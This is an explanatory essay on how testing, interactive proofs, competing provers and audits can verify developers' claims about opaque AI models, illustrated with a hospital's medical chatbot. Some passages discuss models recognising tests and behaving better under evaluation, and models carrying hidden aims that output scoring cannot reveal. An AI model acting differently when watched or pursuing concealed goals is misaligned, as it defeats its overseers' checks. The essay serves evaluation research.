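# Verifying claims about opaque AI models: testing, debate, interpretability and audits

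## What does it take to verify a claim about a model that cannot be read?

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a patient's question, into an output, such as a paragraph of advice. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so people can't read the code to find out whether a model is accurate, safer than its predecessor, or free of hidden aims. They usually start from what the developer says. Verifying a claim about a model means finding out whether it is true without taking the developer's word for it.

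Suppose a company that runs a medical chatbot for hospitals replaces assistant A with assistant B. The company says that B gives dangerous advice in at most 2% of conversations, that it does so less often than A, that it never recommends a lethal dose, that it has no hidden aim of promoting the company's products, and that the B patients now talk to is the same model the company tested. It is hard for a hospital to rely on these statements because B is very hard to read and the company profits if the hospital believes them.

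### Why publishing the weights is not enough

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) calls a model opaque when its properties are "difficult to assess given its description". Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, the people looking at it may lack the training to follow it, or the characteristics and scale of machine learning may make it too hard to follow even for people with both access and training. Publishing B's weights would end the secrecy, and the hospital could hire engineers with the training, but B's scale could still prevent them from understanding it.

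With black-box access to a model, a person can only send it inputs and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to the way most people use ChatGPT. White-box access means being able to read or change the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

White-box access to B would give the hospital a very long list of numbers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even a person who could understand such a system in principle may find it infeasible to go through all of it. A developer who retrains every few weeks may also replace the model before anyone finishes the review. Developers have much the same difficulty reading their models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025)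 describes neural networks as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The same article reports some success with small models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. In one of them, OpenAI found the few connections that decide whether a string of Python code should end in a single or a double quotation mark. Those connections alone were enough for the task, and deleting them made the model fail at it. But this task is much simpler than choosing a dose of insulin, and OpenAI could not interpret large parts of what even these small models compute.

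How B learned may also be hard to understand. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that a network's designers have full access to the training process but may still not understand why it went as it did. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update builds on the results of earlier ones, and the outcome changes with the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how much of the opacity is irreducible.

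Even programs far simpler than a neural network can be mathematically hard to analyze. Take a program that reads 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient and prints a warning only if they satisfy a certain logical formula, a long list of conditions that each involve three of the facts. Anybody can read the formula, but it may be hard to tell whether any combination of facts would trigger the warning. There are $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$, and no known method for this problem, called 3-SAT, avoids an exponentially long search in every case. Canetti and colleagues use 3-SAT to show that choosing the better of two models can be intractable even with full white-box access, if the chosen model's error rate must be within a fixed multiple of the better one's, however small both rates are. The result rests on the common assumption that 3-SAT really is that hard. It also concerns the worst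 case, so it doesn't show that B in particular is beyond analysis, but it does mean that readers may be unable to work out what they want to know about a model even if the company publishes everything about it.

We can still learn about B. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a view that one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. That seems right for claims about how often B gives dangerous advice, since physicians can read the advice, but much less right for claims about whether B has a hidden aim.

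### Who makes the claim

The people who know most about B are the people who sell it. They aren't necessarily lying, but their claims about it are weak evidence, and relying on such claims has already gone wrong in some cases.

In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, which is close to chance on an even mix of the two. The analysis in the Federal Register (2025) gives the likely reason. The complaint alleges that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. A tool could score 98% on academic writing and 53% elsewhere, so an accuracy claim can mislead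 even if the number isn't invented. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

A second case is closer to the medical assistant. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any violation and paid no penalty, so the case doesn't establish the true rate. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that if Pieces advertises accuracy figures in future, it must disclose what each metric means and how it was calculated. Without that information,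 a hospital could neither confirm nor dispute "1 in 100,000", because it would not know which errors the company counted as severe.

The developers of the most capable models have further ways to shape what outsiders hear. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that when developers let outsiders assess non-public material, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, and that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. (Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest here too.)

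Computer scientists would call the company the prover and the hospital the verifier. A prover has more knowledge or computing power and argues for a claim, but nobody has to trust it. A verifier has limited resources and must decide whether the claim is true.

### What a checkable claim has to state

"Dangerous advice in at most 2% of conversations" sounds precise, but a verifier could not test it as it stands.

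It doesn't define dangerous advice. Physicians may disagree about whether it is dangerous to suggest waiting a day before seeing a doctor. Published tests of AI models often have the same gap. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). More than half of them rested on a contested definition of what they measured, or on none. The review itself, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), reports that about two thirds of the benchmark papers gave no human baseline. A hospital would want one, since how it should judge 2% depends on whether physicians give dangerous advice in 1% of such conversations or in 5%.

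The statement also doesn't specify a distribution of inputs, meaning which conversations it covers and in what proportions. If one conversation in fifty is about drug doses, B could give dangerous advice in every one of those and still keep to 2% overall.

Then there is the scoring. Ground truth is the correct answer or label against which someone scores a model's output. For B it might be the majority verdict of three physicians who read the conversation. Ground truth is often costly: physicians' time is expensive, and for a model that predicts how proteins interact it can take a laboratory experiment. Write $D$ for the distribution of conversations, and let $\ell(x, B(x))$ be 1 if the physicians call B's reply to conversation $x$ dangerous and 0 if they don't. B's rate of dangerous advice is then the average

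$$r_B = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell(x, B(x))\right]$$

and the company's first claim is that $r_B \le 0.02$.

A sample of conversations will not pin $r_B$ down exactly, so the claim also needs a tolerance (how far off the answer may be) and a level of confidence (how often the checking procedure may fail by bad luck). Canetti and colleagues build both into their definition of what it means to choose the better of two models. Applied to the two assistants, the verifier's choice has to satisfy

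$$\Pr\left[\, r_{\text{chosen}} \le \alpha \cdot \min(r_A, r_B) + \eta \,\right] \ge 1 - \beta.$$

Here $\eta$ is an additive slack, $\alpha$ a multiplicative one, and $\beta$ the permitted probability of failure. The two kinds of slack have very different effects when harm is rare. Suppose assistant A gives dangerous advice in 0.3% of conversations and assistant B in 0.1%. With an additive slack of one percentage point ($\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$), the verifier may choose either assistant under the definition, although A gives dangerous advice three times as often. With a multiplicative slack of 10% ($\alpha = 1.1$, $\eta = 0$), the verifier has to choose B.

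One party must also carry the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat the examination of a model as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it must bring the evidence. Suppose the physicians read 1,000 conversations and find dangerous advice in 15, or 1.5%. If the company has to prove its claim at the customary 5% threshold, it has failed, because an assistant with a true rate of 2% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. Suppose instead that they find 25, or 2.5%. If the hospital has to prove the claim false, the claim stands even though the observed rate is above 2%, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% would do at least that badly about 15% of the time.

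The hospital could check a version of the claim such as this: a majority of three physicians would call B's advice dangerous in at most 2% of conversations drawn at random from those its own patients have with the assistant, and the test behind this claim would have at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true rate of dangerous advice is 3% or more.

Even then, the verifier should ask what the score is for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, advises evaluators to state the intended decision, the population and the protocol. It also warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still omit much of what it should cover. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out one account in which validity is a property of the inference drawn from a score rather than of the test. A test on written examination cases might support a claim about such cases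 but give a hospital little evidence about how the model would handle frightened patients who leave out half their symptoms.

### Five kinds of claim

The company's five statements differ in what it would take to refute them.

| Kind of claim | The company's statement | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | B gives dangerous advice in at most 2% of conversations | A rate above 2% on the stated distribution |
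| Comparative claim | B does so less often than A | A rate no lower than A's on the same distribution |
| Absence claim | B never recommends a lethal dose | One conversation, however odd, in which it does |
| Internal claim | B has no hidden aim of promoting the company's products | A mechanism inside B that pursues that aim, even if no answer has yet shown it |
| Identity claim | The B in use is the B that the company tested | Any relevant difference between the two |

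Rate claims and comparative claims are about averages, so the previous section applies directly to both. Neither implies the other. For example, if A's rate is 10% and B's is 9%, the comparative claim is true and the rate claim is badly false. A fair comparison requires figures for both assistants from the same distribution, and last year's figures for A and this year's for B may come from different ones.

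An absence claim covers every possible input, including those no ordinary patient would type. A distribution of inputs doesn't help, because it doesn't matter how common an input is. The claim needs a stated set of inputs and a definition of "lethal" that accounts for the patient's weight, age and other drugs.

Scoring outputs may not be enough to verify the internal claim. Two assistants could give the same answers in every conversation anyone has tried, even though one recommends the company's product because it suits the patient and the other because the company sells it. The company would have to specify what it means for B to have an aim. This could mean that B's recommendation would change if a rival made the identical product, though people probably mean more than that by a hidden aim.

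A hospital with black-box access can't check the identity claim by comparing two files, because it never sees them. Companies also change the software around a model, and users change how they use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that for such reasons an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Everything the hospital learns about B from the company's tests depends on the identity claim, because if the model has changed since the tests, the results are about a version its patients no longer use.

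### Ways of checking

Testing means running the model on inputs from the stated distribution, scoring the outputs against ground truth and estimating from the sample how the model behaves in general. It requires only black-box access. The hospital could have physicians grade a few thousand of B's conversations.

In adversarial checking, two parties with opposed interests expose each other's false statements to a verifier. In one version, debate, two AI systems (the debaters) argue before a judge, who is a human or a weaker model. Canetti and colleagues define another setting, refereed learning, in which a weak verifier assesses models with the help of two competing provers, at least one of them honest.

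Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, so they need white-box access. A researcher might look for something inside B that becomes active when the company's products come up, then alter it to see whether the advice changes.

In an audit, an outside party examines a developer's claims or practices. The auditor may test the model, inspect its internals, read company records or interview staff, but access varies a good deal between audits.

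## How much can testing establish, alone or with the owner's help?

Suppose the hospital draws $n$ conversations at random from those its patients have with assistant B, and physicians call the advice dangerous in a fraction $\hat r$ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far $\hat r$ is likely to be from the true rate $r_B$:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat r - r_B| > g\,\right] \le 2e^{-2ng^2}.$$

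Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $n \approx 1.84/g^2$. A margin of error $g$ of one percentage point therefore requires about 18,400 conversations, and halving the margin requires four times as many. The inequality has to cover the worst case, a true failure rate near 50%. When the true rate is about 2%, the measured rate varies less from sample to sample, and the usual normal approximation gives about 750 conversations for a one-point margin.

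Deciding a close case takes more conversations. In the hospital's checkable version of the claim, the test had at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true rate is 3% or more. A test that failed every assistant would satisfy this, so the company will also want an assistant with a true rate of 2% to pass 95% of the time. Meeting both conditions takes about 2,600 conversations, or 7,800 readings if three physicians read each one. Comparing two good assistants takes even more. If A gives dangerous advice in 0.3% of conversations and B in 0.1%, the hospital needs roughly 11,000 conversations with each to have a 95% chance of showing, at the 5% threshold, that B is better.

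### When every test passes

Suppose the physicians read $n$ conversations and find nothing dangerous. If the true rate were $r$, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^n$, which is at most $e^{-rn}$. That bound falls to 5% when $rn = \ln 20$, or about 3. So the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding nothing dangerous in 300 conversations supports a rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million conversations. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. To support that, someone would have to check at least 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

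Clean runs need relatively few tests, since the number grows with $1/g$ rather than $1/g^2$, but good assistants often fail them. An assistant whose true rate of dangerous advice is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has about a 26% chance of giving such advice at least once in 300 conversations.

Even one harmful output per million queries may be too many for a popular product, because a million queries a day would produce one a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They also show that a test can miss a lot if it asks each question only once, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question safely one time and dangerously another. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training, without any tricks to get around the safeguards.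 When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Two of the models also changed places in the ranking after 1,000 answers per request, so a comparison based on one answer per question can favor the wrong model.

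An automatic judge scored these answers, and some of the increase may come from its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000 harmless answers.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of finding rare failures with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, and then sample $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the unsafe version. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original gives answer $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the unsafe version does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, their estimate of the original's probability of harm is

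$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. On the benchmarks tested, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But it needs access to the activations, which the hospital doesn't have. It can also miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording, and innocent rewrites of a request changed the probability of harm by multiple orders of magnitude.

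### Forecasting failures that the test was too small to show

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they used its Claude models. Their method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given bad behavior. Even if every answer in a test was safe, some queries were more likely than others to produce a bad one. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high the probability will be for the worst query in a larger set.

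Write $Q(n)$ for the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$, which they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumption it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 should then produce the bad behavior about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown nothing.

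The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts.

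Like the rule of three, a forecast of this kind assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, but it also assumes that the worst cases follow a regular pattern. Suppose B recommends a lethal dose only to patients who mention one unusual drug, and no test query mentions it. The ten worst queries in the test would not reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test, because generating the true answer for billions of queries was impractical. It seems reasonable to use such forecasts as warnings, but I would not let a company use one to prove a low rate.

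### When the test differs from use

Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the queries themselves change, though they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. The Workado case showed that an accuracy figure measured on academic writing can be badly wrong for marketing text.

B's rate of dangerous advice can differ between the test and real use by up to $\tau$, the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If $\tau$ is 0.05, a true rate of 2% on the test distribution is compatible with 7% among patients. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) point out in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that rates for small groups are more sensitive to a mismatch. If pregnant patients make up 5% of the test conversations, an overall mismatch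 of one percentage point could affect a fifth of that group and change its rate by 20 points.

A model may also recognise a test. Test conversations can have telltale features, such as tidy spelling or a patient who never changes the subject, and B might give more careful advice when these features are present. AI developers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Such remarks show that a model can sometimes tell the difference, though not that it would have acted differently otherwise. Statistically, this is another shift in the inputs. It is a serious one, because if B behaves best in exactly the conversations that physicians read, three million tests without a failure would provide little evidence of how it treats patients.

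The hospital can reduce this problem by sampling its patients' past conversations, which contain no signs of a test for B to detect. But patients would be the first to encounter any failure, so sampling can't replace testing before release.

### Letting the owner do the work

So far the hospital has paid for all the physicians. The company has more money and wants the hospital to accept its claim, so it could do most of the scoring, provided the hospital doesn't have to trust the results.

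Computer scientists study this arrangement as an interactive proof, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects a claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two standard requirements. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means any prover, whatever its strategy, has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

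Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) applied interactive proofs to the results of training in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. Shafer (2026) illustrates the problem in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* with a seller who offers a buyer a model with 80% accuracy. The seller claims to have collected lots of good data and trained the model well. The buyer can confirm the 80% by testing the model on sampled data, but this won't show whether the seller did a good job, because another model of the same kind might have reached 95%.

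In PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") the verifier should accept a model $h$ only if its error $L(h)$ is close to the lowest error in a whole class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible models:

$$L(h) \le \alpha \cdot \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} L(h') + \varepsilon.$$

This resembles Canetti and colleagues' criterion for choosing between two models, but it applies to the whole class instead of a pair. In one kind of protocol, the verifier asks the prover for the correct labels of many inputs, deliberately including some whose labels it already knows. If the prover can't tell which ones these are, it risks being caught whenever it lies.

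How many examples the verifier saves depends heavily on the class of functions. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) considers rules that depend on only $k$ of $n$ yes-or-no facts. If the examples are uniformly random, the verifier needs on the order of $2^k$ of them, however large $n$ is. For five relevant facts, that is on the order of 32 examples, whether the patient's record contains a hundred facts or a million. At the other extreme, Goldwasser and colleagues found a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning from scratch, up to a logarithmic factor. Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions. They consider the problem trivial in that case, and no real company has unlimited computing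 power.

These classes are much simpler than a language model. The hospital's question is also more modest, because it only needs to know how often B gives dangerous advice, not whether B is nearly the best possible assistant.

### Spot-checking the owner's scores

Couteau and colleagues study that question. Their verifier should accept a claimed rate $\sigma$ if the true rate is within $\varepsilon_c$ of it, and reject if the true rate is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. The gap between the two tolerances is $g = \varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_c$, and in between either decision is allowed. Their simplest protocol works like this for the hospital:

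1. The company fixes the model, the scoring rule and the claimed rate $\sigma$.
2. The hospital draws on the order of $1/g^2$ conversations at random and sends them to the company.
3. The company's physicians score every conversation, and the company returns the full list of scores.
4. The hospital rejects the claim if the average of the list is too far from $\sigma$.
5. Otherwise the hospital picks on the order of $1/g$ conversations at random from the list, and its own physicians score them. It rejects the claim if any of their scores differs from the company's.

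Suppose the company claims 2% but the true rate is 5%. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, about 500 contain dangerous advice. To return a list that averages 2%, the company has to mark about 300 of these as safe, so 3% of its entries are false. If the hospital checks 100 entries at random, the chance that it misses every false one is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%.

The hospital needs fewer scores because it only has to check that few entries on a list are false. If it finds no false entries in its sample, it can use the rule of three to bound the fraction that are false. Estimating a rate would take about $1/g^2$ scores. With $g = 0.01$, the company scores about 10,000 conversations and the hospital about 100, ignoring constant factors.

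The constants affect how many conversations each party has to score. If the true rate is 3%, the company has to falsify only 1% of the list, and 100 checks catch this 63% of the time. It takes 300 checks to reach 95%. Both parties also have to allow for bad luck in the sample. With a cautious margin like the one in the proofs by Couteau and colleagues, the company would score about 295,000 conversations instead of 10,000, and the hospital about 1,200 instead of 100. The hospital would still score less than a hundredth as many as the company.

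The order of the steps is essential. If the company knew which entries the hospital would check, it could score those honestly and lie about the rest.

### What the owner's help cannot save

Couteau and colleagues prove that in general the hospital needs at least about $1/g$ scores. Suppose the company's claim is true for a set of conversations, and then just enough additional replies are made dangerous to make it false. A dishonest company can send exactly the messages that an honest one would have sent before the change, so the hospital will notice only if it happens to score one of the changed conversations. Each score has a chance proportional to $g$ of catching one, so the hospital needs on the order of $1/g$ scores.

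The total work doesn't shrink either. The hospital and an honest company together need on the order of $1/g^2$ scores, because otherwise a single tester could play both parts and use fewer scores than the ordinary sampling bound allows. The hospital must also accept some risk of rejecting a true claim. Couteau and colleagues show that, for rates away from 0 and 1, a protocol without this risk would require the two parties to score a constant fraction of all possible inputs.

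Collecting conversations also takes effort. In what Couteau and colleagues call black-box sampling, a party can only draw fresh cases from the real population and can't control the randomness behind them. The hospital then has to draw all of the roughly $1/g^2$ conversations itself, because the company could choose easy ones if it supplied them.

The proof compares two populations. Suppose B gives bad advice to 20% of patients at one hospital and 22% at another. A dishonest company can treat the second hospital exactly as an honest company would treat the first, even inventing conversations to match. The scoring rule is the same at both, so only the hospital's own draws can reveal the difference. Telling 20% from 22% takes on the order of $1/g^2$ draws with $g = 0.01$, however many messages the company and the hospital exchange. The bound is weaker for rates near zero, and on the order of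 $1/g$ draws are enough to test a claim of no failures at all, as in the rule of three.

This may not be a serious obstacle for our hospital, because it already has plenty of conversations and the main expense is physicians' time. But it would have to send all the sampled conversations to the company, and patients may object.

Synthetic conversations avoid the collection problem. In what Couteau and colleagues call gray-box sampling, both parties can run the same public program, which turns a random number into an invented patient conversation. The hospital then needs to generate only the $1/g$ or so conversations that it checks. The parties can take the random numbers from a lottery drawn after the company has fixed the model, so that the company can't steer the choice of cases. The company scores this public set once, and any number of hospitals can spot-check the result. Going from one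 criterion to twenty raises the cautious figure from 295,000 conversations to only about 535,000, although physicians may have to score each conversation again for each criterion.

But such a certificate is about invented patients. It applies to real ones only if there is independent evidence that $\tau$, the distance between the two distributions, is small. The protocol doesn't provide that evidence, and obtaining it may take many real conversations.

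### When the two sides score differently

The spot-check rejects the company's list at the first mismatch. This is too harsh if honest physicians sometimes disagree about what counts as dangerous. Couteau and colleagues allow the two sides' scores to differ completely on a fraction $\rho$ of cases and by at most $\gamma$ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

$$\kappa = \rho + (1-\rho)\gamma.$$

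The hospital now estimates the company's rate from its own physicians' scores, which can shift the estimate by $\kappa$ in either direction. A true claim can look $\kappa$ worse and a false one $\kappa$ better, so the usable gap shrinks from $g$ to $\eta = g - 2\kappa$.

If $g = 0.05$ and the physicians give opposite verdicts in 1% of conversations, then $\kappa = 0.01$ and the usable gap is $\eta = 0.05 - 0.02 = 0.03$. Ignoring constant factors, the company's work rises from $1/g^2 = 400$ scores to $1/\eta^2 \approx 1{,}100$, and the hospital's from $1/g = 20$ to $g/\eta^2 \approx 56$. If the physicians disagreed in 2.5% of conversations, the usable gap would be zero.

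The protocol for this case replaces the list with a series of totals. The company states how many replies in the sample are dangerous, then splits the sample in half and states the number for each half. The hospital checks that the two numbers add up to the total and picks one half at random. They repeat the process on the chosen half until one conversation remains, which takes about 14 splits for a sample of 10,000, and the hospital's physicians score that conversation. If the first total was wrong, the company can't make every later number right. On average, the error per conversation stays the same after each split, so the chance that the physicians' score contradicts the company's final number is at least as large as the difference between the company's stated rate and the rate the physicians would find in the sample.

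The hospital repeats this many times and counts the mismatches. In the example, mismatches should occur at most about 1% of the time if the company is honest and at least about 4% of the time if its claim is false, so the hospital accepts the claim if the observed rate is at most 2.5%.

With a gap this wide, the protocol may not be worth using. For an error probability of 5%, the constants in the proof require about 7,300 scores from the hospital. By Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital could decide the question without the company's help using about 8,200 scores. The constants are probably loose, and the protocol's advantage grows as the gap and the disagreement narrow together, but the theoretical savings don't yet translate into much less time for physicians.

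Disagreement also limits what the hospital can learn. For yes-or-no scores, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works in general if $g$ is below $2\kappa$, whatever resources the parties have. If the hospital's physicians would call 3% of replies dangerous and the two sides disagree on 1%, the company's rate could be anything from 2% to 4%. Verifying a claim with $g = 0.01$ would require the two sides to agree on more than 99.5% of conversations, which seems optimistic for medical advice. The protocol also assumes that the limit on disagreement holds. A company could break that assumption by hiring lenient physicians, and the hospital certifies the rate according to the company's physicians.

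### Claims that are not about averages

These methods work well for claims about rates and for the many other claims that reduce to rates. Couteau and colleagues show how to express accuracy, several definitions of fairness between groups, and calibration (whether events to which a model gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time) as a few averages. A comparative claim reduces to two rates on the same distribution. When both rates are small, the gap $g$ must be small too. Separating 0.3% from 0.1% requires a $g$ of around 0.001, which takes on the order of a million scores for the company and a thousand for the hospital. A second prover, opposed to the first, can reduce the verifier's work in such comparisons.

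Neither a clean test run nor an honest list of scores can establish an absence claim, such as that B never recommends a lethal dose, because both cover only a sample. In theory, interaction could help. Hammond and Adam-Day note that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, which includes checking that no combination of the 100 facts triggers the warning in the 3-SAT example. But to use such a proof for B, the hospital would need B's full description and a mathematical definition of a lethal dose, and the known general methods can require exponential work from the prover.

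The internal claim that B has no hidden aim of promoting the company's products also remains unverified, because the hospital's tests and the company's list both score only B's answers.

The procedure assumes the identity claim, that the model tested is the model used on patients. Couteau and colleagues require the company to fix the model before the hospital draws its sample and to get a new certificate whenever the model changes. But a company that passed the spot-check with one model and used another on patients would defeat the protocol without falsifying any scores. The hospital therefore needs separate evidence that the two models are the same, which is a task for audits and cryptography.

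## What does a second, opposed party add?

Suppose assistant B gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations and assistant A in 0.3%. To confirm that B is safer, the hospital would have to score on the order of a thousand conversations itself, even after the company had scored a million. Now suppose a rival company wants to show that B is no safer than A, so it scores the same million conversations and looks for mistakes in the first company's scores. The hospital trusts neither company, but in theory it now needs to score only one conversation itself, as long as one of the two companies is honest.

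### Two lawyers before a judge

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) introduced this arrangement with the example of a court. Two lawyers know every detail of a case, and the judge has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right, because then his client wins. The other wants to mislead the judge, who doesn't know which lawyer is which. In the formal version, a verifier with limited computing power questions provers with unlimited computing power, and at least one prover is truthful.

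In their simplest protocol, the verifier asks every prover for an example of something and checks whatever comes back. If nobody sends a valid example, the verifier can conclude that none exists, provided the truthful prover would have known of one and sent it. The hospital would ask both companies for a conversation in which B recommends a lethal dose. If neither could produce one, and the truthful company would have known of any that existed, the hospital could conclude that B never does this, which no number of random tests could prove. In practice, a rival that has searched for a month may still have missed such a conversation.

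Another of their protocols determines which side wins a game, such as a version of chess that must end within a reasonable number of moves. The verifier shows both provers a position and asks which side wins with perfect play. If they disagree, it makes them play the game out, each taking the side it said would win. The truthful prover has chosen the winning side and plays perfectly, so it wins. The verifier only has to know the rules. With more provers, the verifier makes two who disagree play each other, dismisses the loser and repeats until everyone left agrees. This works even if all but one are lying.

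Many other problems can be rewritten as games of this kind. Feige and colleagues proved that their verifier can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A single prover was later shown to be enough for the same problems, but it seems to need many rounds of questions. According to Kol and Raz's *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that two opposed provers need only one round for these problems. With many rounds, two opposed provers are enough for every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class.

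### Checking a computation

Kol and Raz suggest using competing provers in cloud computing. A customer sends the same computation to two rival cloud companies and can identify the correct result if at least one is reliable. This takes a single round, while an earlier protocol with one company takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to the computation's longest chain of sequential steps.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and tried it on live cloud servers (*Refereed delegation of computation*, 2013). If two servers return different results, the customer looks for the first step where their computations differ. The customer compares short fingerprints of the servers' records halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons, after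 which the customer runs the disputed step itself.

Such methods don't carry over directly to opaque models. Canetti and colleagues point out in *Refereed Learning* that these methods verify fully specified computations whose inputs the customer can read in full. The hospital might use them to confirm that a server ran B on a patient's question, but not to find out whether B's advice was safe.

### Choosing between two models

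*Refereed Learning* focuses on choosing the better of two opaque models. Suppose a drug laboratory has to choose between two models that predict whether a given pair of proteins will bind. Checking a prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment. Each model's developer acts as a prover and promotes its own model.

The two models' losses, $L_1$ and $L_2$, are here the fractions of protein pairs on which they are wrong. As in the first section, the laboratory's choice must satisfy $L_{\text{chosen}} \le \alpha \cdot \min(L_1, L_2) + \eta$ with probability at least $1 - \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the multiplicative slack and $\eta$ the additive slack. In refereed learning, this must hold whichever of the two provers is honest and whatever the other one does.

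That is a stronger guarantee than a single prover can give. A verifier who catches a lone prover lying can reject the claim but still has no answer. Under Kol and Raz's definitions, a verifier with one prover may end by reporting that the prover cheated, but a verifier with two must find the right answer with high probability.

If the laboratory can accept some additive slack, the protocol is simple:

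1. The laboratory draws on the order of $1/\eta^2$ protein pairs at random and sends them to both developers.
2. Each developer reports the experimental result for every pair.
3. Where the two reports agree, the laboratory accepts them.
4. The first time they differ, the laboratory does that experiment itself. From then on it uses only the reports of the developer who was right.
5. The laboratory chooses the model with fewer errors on the sample.

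Because one developer is honest, any result that both report must be true. If their reports differ, the laboratory can identify the liar by checking the first difference, so it does at most one experiment. With a single developer, it would need on the order of $1/\eta$ experiments.

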